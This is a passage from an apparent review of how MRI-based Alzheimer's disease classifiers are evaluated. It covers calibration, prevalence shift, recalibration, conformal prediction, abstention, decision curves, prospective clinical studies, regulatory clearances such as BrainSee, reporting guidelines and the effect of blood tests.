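Small bins make the ECE unreliable. In a bin of ten people, one diagnosis changes the observed share by ten percentage points. A perfectly calibrated network tested on 100 people, spread evenly over ten bins, would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance. With 1,000 people, it would be about 0.03. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) reports a calibration error of 4.5% for a model that predicts AD from MRI measurements and demographic data, using a version of the measure that squares the gaps. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, but according to the paper, such intervals can be misleading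 for this measure.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a result

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. The table shows how a network with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity would classify 1,000 people.

| Prevalence | People with AD flagged | People without AD flagged | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 | 75 | 85% | 85% |
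| 10% | 85 | 135 | 39% | 98% |

A predicted probability needs a similar correction, which is simplest with odds, the probability of AD divided by the probability of not having it:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose a network calibrated at 50% prevalence gives someone a 0.80 probability of AD, which is odds of 4. At 10% prevalence, the prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the person's odds fall to 0.44 and the probability to 0.31. The corrected probability exceeds 0.50 only for people whose original probability was above 0.90.

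Correcting a classifier's probabilities for a hospital's AD prevalence assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated and that the hospital knows its prevalence. It also assumes that people with AD look the same on scans at the hospital as in the original data, and that people without AD do too. The last assumption fails when the comparison group changes from healthy volunteers to patients with other dementias, because the network will flag more of these patients as having AD than it did healthy volunteers.

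Developers can also create a prevalence shift by balancing the classes in the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026) predicted people's next diagnosis from cognitive tests, brain measurements and other tabular data. They oversampled people whose diagnosis got worse. People to whom the model gave a 20% to 30% probability of remaining healthy did so much more often than that, which the researchers attribute partly to the oversampling. The ECE was 0.095 for the healthy class, compared with 0.040 for MCI and 0.034 for dementia.

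### Recalibrating with diagnosed patients

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's probabilities with a single number, the temperature T. For two diagnoses, it divides the logarithm of the odds by T, so with T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The developer chooses the T that best fits the diagnoses of people who were not in the training set. This takes relatively few people because there is only one number to estimate. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same.

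Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change in prevalence. It leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged whatever the temperature, but a fall in prevalence from 50% to 10% should turn 0.50 into 0.10. Platt scaling can make this correction because it also adds a constant to the log-odds. Isotonic regression is more flexible, since it can fit any curve that never decreases, but it needs more data.

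*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on a model that predicts progression from MCI. Prevalence shifted by 32.8 percentage points between ADNI's first phase and its later phases. The calibration slope in the later phases was 2.06. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher one means predictions are too close to the middle. The researchers recalibrated the model on half of the later participants and tested it on the rest. After Platt scaling, the interval for the slope included 1. After isotonic regression with 205 people, the slope was 0.14, which means the predictions were far too extreme.

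Any of these methods can fail if a hospital uses a correction estimated on ADNI. *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities* (2026) deliberately keeps the temperatures it fitted on ADNI when testing on other cohorts, and notes that such calibration is known to hold poorly when the cohort changes. A hospital needs data from its own diagnosed patients to recalibrate reliably.

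### Measured calibration on T1-weighted scans

In *AdaptAD*, Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of separating CN, MCI and AD, including 3D networks. Their own network was first trained on everyday photographs and reads each scan as 16 slices, each combined with its two neighbours. They trained on ADNI and calibrated each network with a temperature and an adjustment for each diagnosis, using 72 people per fold. They then locked their method and tested it once on OASIS-3. The AUCs below are averages over the three diagnoses.

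| Method | AUC, ADNI (421 people) | ECE, ADNI | AUC, OASIS-3 (988 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptAD | 0.745 | 0.045 | 0.780 |
| Same network with all weights retrained | 0.708 | 0.068 | 0.780 |
| 3D network pretrained on medical images | 0.710 | 0.021 | 0.749 |
| 3D network trained from scratch | 0.616 | 0.106 | 0.753 |
| Regression on regional brain measurements | 0.719 | 0.054 | 0.744 |

With 421 people, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.04. The pretrained 3D network's ECE of 0.021 is therefore weak evidence that it is better calibrated than AdaptAD. Only the 3D network trained from scratch has an ECE clearly higher than chance would explain.

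AdaptAD's AUC was slightly higher on OASIS-3 than on ADNI, but its predicted risks were too high, with a calibration error of 0.24 to 0.27. Checking only the AUC would have missed this problem. The share of people with MCI or AD was 48% in ADNI and 26% in OASIS-3. Adjusting the odds for this difference would lower a predicted 0.60 probability of impairment to 0.36, so prevalence could explain much of the error. However, the OASIS-3 patients were also less severely ill, and the two datasets used different labelling rules.

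### The same transformer on AIBL and OASIS-3

A second study shows that prevalence cannot fully explain poor calibration on OASIS-3. Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, trained a transformer called NITROGEN on ADNI. It uses tabular data rather than images: cortical thickness in many regions, age, sex, education, a genetic risk factor and spinal-fluid proteins.

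For AD against CN, the average AUC was 0.924 on ADNI, 0.901 on AIBL and 0.710 on OASIS-3. Most of the models in the study were reasonably calibrated on ADNI and AIBL, but all were worse calibrated on OASIS-3. AD accounted for 14% of the AIBL records and 15% of the OASIS-3 records, compared with 43% of the training records. Something other than prevalence must therefore have made OASIS-3 harder than AIBL, such as milder disease, different labels or differences in the scans. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues instead attribute the loss of performance on OASIS-3 to its case mix, which had more healthy people and fewer patients.

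The paper shows calibration errors only in graphs, but its other results imply a minimum. In one training run, the transformer labelled about 1,355 OASIS-3 records as AD, which requires a probability of at least 0.5, but only 22% of them were from people with AD. These records alone imply an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.14. The paper describes the model as well calibrated across cohorts, but on OASIS-3 that can only mean it is better calibrated than the alternatives.

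### Calibration on slice datasets

Adeyemi reports an ECE of 0.084 and a Brier score of 0.153 for ADD-Net+, on 960 slices from the single collection used to train it. This Brier score sums the squared errors for all four classes. Adeyemi compares it with a random-guessing score of 1.5, which assumes that each guess picks one class with complete certainty. A fairer baseline is to predict the overall class frequencies for every slice, which would score 0.61.

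According to Adeyemi, calibration is good in the high-confidence bins, which hold most of the slices, and the gaps between confidence and accuracy in the other bins are mild. This description is hard to reconcile with the ECE of 0.084. If the high-confidence bins were perfectly calibrated, the other 205 slices would need an average gap of 0.39 to produce it. Judging by the median confidence in each class, average confidence was about 0.82, while accuracy was 0.90, so the network was probably underconfident overall. Label smoothing could explain this.

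The error on new people could be larger, because slices of one person may be in both the training and test sets. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) measured this effect in brain tumour classifiers. Splitting by image instead of by patient lowered the ECE of all four networks, in one case from 0.032 to 0.003. Leakage makes a network look better calibrated as well as more accurate. The same doubt applies to the "calibration reliability" of 0.991 that Deenadayalan and Shantharajah (2026) report in *PredatorNet*. They write that they split the slices by participant, but also that future work will enforce verified separation of subjects.

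### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A single network does not show how much its output depends on chance during training. In a deep ensemble, the developer trains several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. If five networks give one scan probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, the average is 0.77, but the wide spread is a sign that the prediction may be unreliable.

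Monte Carlo dropout uses one network to imitate an ensemble. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to limit overfitting. Developers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs each scan through the network many times, with different units missing each time. According to the review *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (2022), it is hard to find the best dropout rate and the best places in the network to apply dropout.

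Neither method needs diagnoses beyond those in the training set, but neither offers a guarantee. Networks trained on the same cohort can all make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove they are right. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) tested ensembles that outline brain lesions on MRI. For one design, a single network's score fell from 71.2 to 51.6 on scans from a different source, and the score from averaging five networks fell almost as much, from 72.5 to 53.5.

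Disagreement between models can still help identify the predictions most likely to be wrong. Hariharan and colleagues used five models to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having too little relevant training data. This uncertainty was 1.2 to 1.5 times as high on 300 people from OASIS-3 as on ADNI. The most uncertain 30% of the OASIS-3 records contained about 61% of the errors, and the other 70% contained the remaining 39%, so a prediction in the more uncertain group was nearly four times as likely to be wrong. The ensemble's inputs included clinical and cognitive scores, so an ensemble that uses only scans may perform differently.

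### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. The developer chooses how often the set must contain the correct diagnosis, 90% of the time for example, and follows these steps:

1. Set aside n diagnosed people who played no part in training.
2. For each of them, calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A high value means the network did badly.
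3. Sort these values and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 people, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new person, include every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier assigns a scan probabilities of 0.8 for AD and 0.2 for CN, the set is {AD}. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both diagnoses, which amounts to abstention.

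The guarantee holds even if the network is poorly calibrated, though a bad network produces larger sets. But the 90% is an average over everyone. If 10% of people have AD, the sets could include the correct diagnosis for 98% of healthy people and only 18% of patients and still reach 90% overall. Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis prevents this but requires enough people with each. With fewer than nine patients, the method can guarantee 90% for patients only by including AD in every set.

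The guarantee also requires the new people and the people set aside to come from the same population, which is usually not the case at a new site. Separate thresholds for each diagnosis keep the guarantee if only the prevalence changes, because each threshold depends only on people with that diagnosis. They lose it if a new scanner changes how those people's scans look, and the hospital then has to set new thresholds using its own diagnosed patients.

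### Detecting unfamiliar scans

A network trained to distinguish AD from CN will assign one of these labels to any image, including a scan of a tumour. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to identify scans unlike those used in training. The simplest detector flags scans for which the network's highest probability is low. Others measure disagreement within an ensemble, or how far the network's internal features for a scan lie from those for the training scans. None of these methods requires further diagnostic labels, but the developer needs some held-out scans similar to the training data to choose a cut-off.

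*Improving Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) describes a typical test on networks that outline white-matter damage and brain regions. Each detector gives every scan one uncertainty score, and the AUC measures how well the scores separate scans that resemble the training data from those that don't. For detectors that produce a value for each voxel, the score is the average over the whole volume, so a small abnormality may barely change it.

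A high AUC in this test does not show that the detector finds the scans the network would misread. The atrophy-rating network that Mårtensson and colleagues trained on ADNI worked about as well at one outside clinic as on ADNI, but failed at another. A detector that rejected every scan from both clinics would have discarded many accurate readings. Conversely, if a patient with LATE is scanned on a type of scanner used in the training data, the scan may not look unusual, so the detector would accept it and the network would probably misclassify it as AD.

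### Judging a system that abstains

A system's accuracy on the cases it answers nearly always rises when it answers fewer, so a single accuracy figure is not very informative. A risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among answered cases at each level of coverage, the share of cases answered. To draw it, the developer sorts the test cases by confidence and removes the least certain ones step by step. Readers can then compare two systems at the same coverage, which matters for results like those at Mass General Brigham, where the system left 71% of scans unclassified.

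Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues report two points on such a curve for AD against CN. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when both diagnoses have a probability of 0.5, and refused cases whose entropy was above a fixed limit. These were the cases where the more likely diagnosis had a probability below about 0.68.

| Rule | Cases answered, of 882 | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
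| Answer everyone | 882 (100%) | 86.2% |
| Refuse on entropy | 774 (87.8%) | 89.3% |
| Refuse on entropy, raised when important tests are missing | 756 (85.7%) | 90.0% |

Under the last rule, the model abstained on 126 cases, on which its accuracy was 63.5%. This removed about 46 of the 122 errors but also 80 correct answers. The adjustment for missing tests had little effect, adding 18 abstentions and removing about seven more errors. These figures are probably optimistic because they come from the same 882 records the researchers used to choose the model's settings and tune the rule.

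A system can also have high accuracy on the cases it answers while missing many patients. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 people have AD, a system might refuse to classify 150 people, including 60 of the patients. If it then detects 24 of the other 40 patients and clears 780 of the 810 healthy people it classifies, its accuracy on answered cases is about 95%, but it has found only 24 of the 100 patients.

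Two of the studies above suggest that classifiers could abstain mainly on people who are ill. In the forecasts by Hariharan and colleagues, the epistemic uncertainty about future severity, measured as a standard deviation, was almost eight times as high for people with dementia as for healthy people. With a single cut-off on that value, a model would abstain far more often on people with dementia. In ADD-Net+, confidence was lowest for the very mild dementia class.

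Developers of classifiers that can abstain should report sensitivity and specificity for the classified cases, and the abstention rate for each diagnosis, level of severity, age group, ethnic group and scanner. They should also test the abstention rule at a new site without changing the cut-off, because both the error rate and the abstention rate may change there. A complete evaluation also counts the errors doctors make on the cases where the classifier abstains.

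### Decision curves

Calibration and accuracy do not show whether using a classifier would lead to better decisions. That depends on how harmful a missed patient is compared with a false alarm. Decision-curve analysis expresses this through a threshold probability t, the lowest risk at which a doctor would act, for example by ordering an amyloid PET scan. A threshold of 20% means that the doctor would accept four unnecessary PET scans to find one patient. The net benefit of a rule is

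net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of people with the disease whom the rule flags, FP is the number of people without it whom the rule flags, and N is the total. The curve plots this value over a range of thresholds, along with the results of acting on everyone and on no one.

If the earlier example network, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%, returns only a yes or no, its net benefit at 10% prevalence and a threshold of 20% is 0.085 − 0.135 × 0.25 = 0.051. This is equivalent to finding about five patients per 100 people with no false alarms. Scanning everyone would have a net benefit of −0.125, and scanning no one always has a net benefit of zero. The network's net benefit falls to zero at a threshold of 39%, which is the share of its positive results that are correct. At a threshold of 50%, its net benefit is −0.05, so a doctor with that threshold would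 do better to ignore it.

In *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, the model had a positive net benefit in ADNI's later phases at thresholds above 5%, both before and after Platt scaling. That result applies to the mix of patients in those phases. When a network returns probabilities, the doctor compares them directly with the threshold, so miscalibration changes who gets the PET scan. If the network overestimates risk, as AdaptAD did on OASIS-3, a doctor who intends to scan patients with at least a 20% risk will also scan people whose true risk is well below that.

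## Prospective studies, marketed software and evidence requirements

A decision curve shows what would happen if doctors always acted on a classifier's output. In practice, doctors may ignore the output, trust it too much or already have the information it provides. Researchers can learn how the output affects their decisions only by studying the software in clinics, with patients whose diagnosis or outcome is still unknown. In a large European project, software that combined MRI with other tests made doctors more confident but not measurably more accurate.

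### What retrospective tests leave out

A retrospective test uses existing scans and diagnoses, so researchers can drop people whose diagnosis stayed unclear or whose scan was poor. In a prospective study, researchers set the entry rules first and then, ideally, enrol every eligible patient in order of arrival. This lets them count the patients for whom the software gives no usable answer.

Even a prospective study may leave out most of a clinic's patients. In *Applying Automated MR-Based Diagnostic Methods to the Memory Clinic*, Klöppel and colleagues (2015) screened 1,303 people referred to a dementia clinic in Freiburg, Germany, over three years. Of these, 961 were left out because they needed no new MRI scan. Some had been scanned recently, some were cognitively normal, and some had another clear cause for their symptoms, such as a stroke. Patients with typical dementia often had a CT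 scan instead. The main analyses covered 134 people with dementia and 28 with MCI, about one in eight of those referred. Klöppel and colleagues think these people were harder to diagnose than the clinic's average patient.

A memory clinic in Oslo also ran its brain-measuring software on a selected set of scans. According to *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025), these scans usually came from the hospital's own research scanner, and most were of the patients, about a third of the total, who had arrived without a recent MRI. The other patients brought scans from elsewhere, which are the most likely to cause problems for software.

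### From silent running to a trial

A hospital can test a classifier in three steps, each of which can reveal failures that the previous one misses.

In silent running, the software processes every new scan, but the treating doctors do not see the result, so it does not influence care or put patients at risk. Researchers later compare the predictions with the diagnoses. Silent running can reveal scans that the software cannot process, a cut-off that does not suit the hospital, or a drop in accuracy after a scanner upgrade.

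A reader study compares doctors' accuracy when they interpret the same scans with and without the software's output. Even accurate software may not improve their accuracy if they misunderstand the output, follow it when it is wrong, or learn nothing new from it. However, reader studies usually use previously collected scans and a mix of cases that the researchers chose.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients or clinics get the software, then compare patients' outcomes, such as how long they wait for a correct diagnosis and how many have an unnecessary PET scan. A trial can show that more accurate readings do not change treatment, or that false alarms do more harm than the extra detections do good. Without randomisation, doctors might use the software mainly for patients who are hard to diagnose, which would make it look worse than it is.

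### A classifier in the Freiburg clinic

The Freiburg study was in effect a silent run, since the doctors did not receive the classifier's predictions. The classifier was a linear support vector machine rather than a deep network. Klöppel and colleagues trained it on more than 1,600 scans from ADNI, AIBL and four memory clinics, none of which came from the scanner used for the test. The reference standard was a panel's diagnosis for dementia and the diagnosis at follow-up for MCI.

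The classifier separated people with dementia from 18 healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.97. Its AUC for separating AD from the other groups, including other dementias, was 0.76, compared with 0.96 in the training data. The 0.76 may be slightly too high, because the panel that made the diagnoses had already looked at the same MRI scans.

Of the 28 people with MCI, 12 progressed to dementia and 16 remained stable. The classifier's AUC was 0.73 and the doctors' was 0.81. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.93 for the classifier's AUC, so the study cannot show which was better. At its standard cut-off, the classifier flagged only about three of the 12 people who progressed.

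Klöppel and colleagues decided in advance that the classifier would count as useful if it could make a diagnosis with a positive predictive value above 90% in at least 15% of patients, or rule one out with a negative predictive value above 95% in at least 25%. For MCI, it never reached either predictive value. In separating AD from frontotemporal dementia, its positive predictive value was always above 90%, but 122 of the 134 patients had AD, so diagnosing AD in everyone would have been right 91% of the time.

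The doctors' ratings show that help would be most useful in predicting whether MCI will progress. After seeing the MRI scan, they were certain of the type of dementia in 80% of cases, but very certain about progression in only 29% of MCI cases.

### Doctors with and without the PredictND tool

PredictND, a tool tested in four European memory clinics, compares each patient's cognitive tests, MRI measurements, spinal-fluid proteins and other data with those of earlier AD patients and controls. It then averages the comparisons, giving more weight to the tests that best separate the two groups. The result is an index from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that the patient's data more closely resemble those of people with AD.

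In *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression*, Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues (2019) followed 429 patients for an average of 1.7 years. At the start, 199 had MCI and 230 had memory complaints but normal test results. A doctor predicted whether each patient would get worse, first without the decision support tool and then with it. At follow-up, a clinician who did not know the prediction reassessed the patient and made the reference diagnosis.

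The doctors changed 56 predictions after using the tool, 29 from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong. This raised the number of correct predictions from 328 to 330. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 3.0 percentage points to a gain of 3.9. Predicting that nobody would get worse would have been right for 345 patients but would have missed all 84 who did.

The doctors' confidence nevertheless rose by four points on a 100-point scale. Part of that rise may have come from considering the patient a second time, typically four weeks later. The study couldn't rule this out because it had no comparison group that repeated the assessment without the tool. If confidence rises while accuracy stays the same, a doctor may be less willing to order another test or revise a wrong prediction.

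The tool looked more useful for the 203 patients whose index was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. For them, the tool alone was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the doctors without it, but the doctors who used it gained only 3 points, which could be due to chance. They may have overruled the tool when it was right. Unlike a silent run, a reader study or trial can reveal this kind of loss.

The same project also tested the tool for diagnosing the cause of symptoms in 747 patients with memory complaints, MCI or dementia (*Impact of a Clinical Decision Support Tool on Dementia Diagnostics*, 2019). Doctors changed 13% of their diagnoses when they used the tool. Their confidence rose by three points, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

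PredictND combines many tests, so neither study isolates the contribution of MRI. MRI may add little in a clinic that already tests memory thoroughly. Quek, Fung and colleagues studied a memory-clinic cohort in *Combining neuropsychological assessment and structural neuroimaging to identify early Alzheimer's disease* and concluded that MRI measurements add little to reliable cognitive tests in detecting early AD.

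### Radiologists with a volume report

Other software reports the size of brain regions, usually as percentiles, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis. If a patient's hippocampus is at the 5th percentile, 5% of comparable healthy people have a smaller one.

In *Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia* (Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues, 2021), nine readers assessed 45 scans twice, once with an automated volumetry report and once without. Sixteen of the people scanned had AD and 14 had frontotemporal dementia, diagnosed by clinical examination and spinal fluid tests. The other 15 had come to the clinic with memory concerns but had normal results. The table shows how well the readers separated normal from abnormal scans. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the other two measures.

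| Readers (three in each group) | Sensitivity: without, with report | Specificity: without, with report | Balanced accuracy: without, with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 69%, 80% | 76%, 80% | 72%, 80% |
| Registrars (in specialist training) | 76%, 81% | 82%, 69% | 79%, 75% |
| Image analysts (not doctors) | 70%, 86% | 78%, 69% | 74%, 77% |
| All nine | 72%, 82% | 79%, 72% | 75%, 77% |

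Pemberton and colleagues emphasise the statistically significant gain in sensitivity. The readers also called more healthy scans abnormal, though that change was not significant. Much of the gain may therefore have come from readers being more willing to call any scan abnormal. Only the consultants improved in both sensitivity and specificity. The report also made readers more confident when they wrongly called a healthy scan abnormal.

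The study was artificial in some ways. Two thirds of the people had dementia, their average age was only 61, and readers who called a scan abnormal had to choose between two diseases. The report's percentiles were based largely on ADNI volunteers, so software that measures volumes still depends on research cohorts.

A smaller study suggests that radiologists should not rely on brain volumes alone. In *Automatic normative quantification of brain tissue volume* (2018), Vernooij, Jasperse and colleagues gave radiologists the scans, the volumes or both for 42 memory-clinic patients. The radiologists were less accurate with only the volumes than with only the scans. Adding the volumes to the scans improved accuracy for AD but not for frontotemporal dementia. The reference standard was the clinical diagnosis.

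Comparisons between classifiers and radiologists are still often small and based on research scans. *Reliability and diagnostic performance of an automated MRI-based classifier compared with radiologists* (Zholshybek, Abdurakhmanova and colleagues, 2026) used 38 ADNI scans, 18 of them from people with AD.

### Software that measures and software that predicts

Regulators authorise software for a stated use, which for much dementia MRI software is measurement. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared two such programs, Neurophet AQUA AD Plus and a version of Siemens's AI-Rad Companion Brain MR, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K252496* and *510(k) K253057*, which reproduce FDA data. Both are classed as automated radiological image processing software. The Neurophet program measures small brain changes relevant to evaluating AD, according to Xtalks' *Neurophet’s AI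 Software for Alzheimer’s Disease Imaging Is FDA-Cleared*.

Both programs went through the 510(k) process, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance in this category does not mean the FDA has found that a program can diagnose AD. Pemberton and colleagues noted in 2021 that most commercial volume reports had not been evaluated beyond what approval required.

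BrainSee, from the Californian company Darmiyan, is software that helps doctors judge whether a patient with MCI will get worse. The FDA authorised it as a new type of device in January 2024. It is meant for people aged 55 to 95 whose MCI affects memory. It uses brain volumes from a T1-weighted scan, age, sex and two cognitive scores to calculate a number from 0 to 100. A number above 50 means the patient is more like people who developed AD dementia within five years than like people who did not. The number is not a probability, and the FDA says doctors should not base decisions on it alone or use it to diagnose MCI.

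The FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *BrainSee*, describes a retrospective test on 198 patients from 27 North American sites. The reference standard was the clinical diagnosis over five years.

| | BrainSee above 50 | BrainSee below 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed AD dementia | 86 | 32 | 118 |
| Did not | 3 | 77 | 80 |

Sensitivity was 73% and specificity was 96%. The lower end of the interval for sensitivity was 65%, below the 70% target. The FDA accepted this shortfall partly because patients with MCI who get a false negative would probably still have follow-up visits.

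The test left out another 209 patients who met the entry criteria but whose outcome was unknown, mostly because they had not been followed for five years. This probably made the sample overrepresent patients who progressed, because a patient who developed dementia after one year had a known outcome, whereas one who stayed stable had to remain in the study for all five. In the final sample, 60% had progressed. If the true share in a clinic were 30%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the share of positive results that are correct would fall from 97% to 89%, and the share of negative results that are correct would rise from 71% to 89%.

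The test also excluded poor-quality scans and people who had previously had a stroke. Of the 198 patients, 178 were White, seven were Black and seven were Asian. In a separate usability test, 15 doctors made three errors in which they misunderstood the software's output or purpose.

BrainSee was still the only device in its category in June 2026, according to Innolitics' *QWT · Prognostic Assessment Software Of Mild Cognitive Impairment*. In October, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) included brain MRI software that may help predict long-term progression from MCI to AD. FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, can lag behind the agency's decisions because a product is added only after its decision summary has been published.

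TRACE4AD, from the Italian company DeepTrace Technologies, carries the CE mark required to sell a medical device in the European Union. It has a broader stated use, which is to support staging, diagnosis and prognosis by combining an MRI scan with cognitive tests. Doctors make the final decision. The software uses support vector machines rather than a deep network.

In *AI-based staging, causal hypothesis and progression of subjects at risk*, Aresta, Nemni and colleagues (2025) tested the software on people from ADNI and three Italian centres. The team's listed affiliations include DeepTrace. In 341 people, the software predicted progression to AD dementia within two years with 89% sensitivity and 82% specificity.

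Aresta and colleagues also compared the software's suggested cause with biomarkers in 112 people. They report a positive predictive value of 91%, a negative predictive value of 100% and an accuracy of 91%. If these figures describe a choice between AD and not AD, the software must have suggested AD for at least 106 of the 112 people. Its specificity would then be no higher than about 38%, and its accuracy would be high mainly because most of the people had AD.

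The evidence behind a CE mark is harder to check than the evidence behind an FDA decision like the one on BrainSee. Private organisations called notified bodies assess most medical software for the European market. EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, and software of this kind would not normally fall into either group.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

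Researchers have agreed on three sets of questions that would expose many of the faults in published AD classifiers:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for reporting prediction models. It asks researchers to justify the sample size, describe how the development and test data differ, and report calibration as well as discrimination.
- CLAIM, updated in 2024, is a checklist for AI in medical imaging. It asks how the researchers chose the sample size, whether they tested on external data, and at what level they separated the training and test sets, such as image, patient or institution. An answer of "image" would immediately warn a reader about leakage.
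- PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge whether a study's results are likely to be biased. It has separate questions for developing a model and for testing it, including whether there were enough participants.

The 2019 guidance for the original PROBAST recommended that an external test include at least 100 people with the outcome. The AIBL and OASIS tests by Wen and colleagues, with 76 and 78 AD patients, were too small by that standard, as was the Freiburg test of progression, with 12.

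Compliance with the rest appears poor, judging by the external tests and leakage statements missing from the studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed. In *Deep learning for Alzheimer’s disease*, Shaikh, Jeyabose and Arjunan (2025) compare four studies that combined several kinds of brain scan. They credit only one with robust validation, and that study trained and tested within ADNI. These reviews did not score studies against the three guidelines, so they give only a rough picture of compliance.

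Following a reporting checklist does not make a study sound, since disclosing an image-level split, as Adeyemi did for ADD-Net+, does not correct it.

### Rules for test sites, updates and monitoring

When the FDA authorised BrainSee, it set conditions for all devices of that type. The test data must be independent of the training data and must represent the patients doctors see in ordinary practice. Manufacturers must report objective measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. The conditions do not cover calibration or set a minimum number of sites.

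Darmiyan must also study BrainSee after release in groups that its first test barely covered. These include Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, people with less education or with other illnesses, and people treated outside specialist centres. The study must track what happens to patients who receive a wrong result. Because the prediction covers five years, results will take a long time.

Updates are a separate problem because retraining a network can change which scans it misclassifies, even if its average accuracy improves. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a plan for future changes along with the product. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. A sound plan would specify the test data and the minimum performance required of each update, overall and in each patient group.

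The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and review data on a device for as long as it is in use. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including sufficiently representative training and test data, but these requirements were not due to apply to medical devices until August 2027 at the earliest.

A hospital can do some monitoring without waiting for diagnoses by tracking the share of scans that the software rejects, the share it flags and the average score on each scanner. A sudden change after a scanner upgrade would be a reason to investigate. The hospital also needs to check a sample of results against later diagnoses or biomarkers, because the share of flagged patients can stay stable even if the software is flagging the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that few studies test whether a classifier stays accurate over time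 or fits into a clinic's routine.

### What blood tests change

Blood tests can now help show whether a patient has Alzheimer's pathology, which structural MRI detects poorly. In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test to help diagnose AD, Lumipulse, for people aged 55 or older with symptoms. It measures the ratio of a form of tau to a form of amyloid. According to the FDA, the main study tested blood samples from 499 people with cognitive impairment. About 92% of those with a positive result had amyloid plaques according to a PET scan or spinal-fluid test, and 97% of those with a negative result did not. Fewer than 20% of the results were indeterminate.

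An MRI classifier that only separates AD from healthy ageing is therefore less useful to a clinic with access to these tests. Doctors will still need MRI for other reasons. *Clinical Pathways Matter for Multimodal Deep Learning in Early Alzheimers Disease Detection* (2026) notes that they order it mainly to exclude other causes of symptoms, such as damaged blood vessels. A scan also shows how much brain tissue a patient has lost, which may help predict how soon someone with amyloid will decline.

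Another use for AI is monitoring patients during treatment. Drugs that remove amyloid can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, known as amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), and patients need repeated scans to detect them. In September 2026 a panel of neuroradiologists and Alzheimer's specialists supported the conditional use of AI to help find ARIA, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI May Help Detect ARIA on MRI During Alzheimer's Therapy* (2026). Existing AD classifiers are not suited to this task because they read T1-weighted scans, and ARIA is usually visible on other types of MRI. A network would also need to be trained on examples of ARIA.

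Blood tests will also change which patients are assessed with a classifier. *Computerized decision support to optimally funnel patients* describes a system that orders tests one at a time, depending on how certain the diagnosis is so far. The study uses data from 883 people in two memory-clinic cohorts. If a clinic does a blood test first and uses an MRI classifier only when the result is unclear, the classifier will get few easy cases. A developer would have to test it on patients with unclear blood results, because its accuracy on everyone who enters the clinic would overstate its accuracy on this group.

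For developers, the main benefit of blood tests may be better labels. A blood sample costs far less than a PET scan and is easier to obtain than spinal fluid, so a hospital could check the diagnoses of thousands of people already in its archive if it had stored their blood. Developers could then remove many of the patients wrongly diagnosed with AD and check whether wrong diagnoses explain the gaps between ethnic groups.

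Labels based on blood tests would not necessarily raise a classifier's score. Amyloid builds up before atrophy appears, so a network trained to predict the blood result would have to label some people with normal-looking scans as positive. Developers might also exclude everyone with an indeterminate result to make the labels cleaner, but that would again remove the unclear cases that clinics have to deal with.
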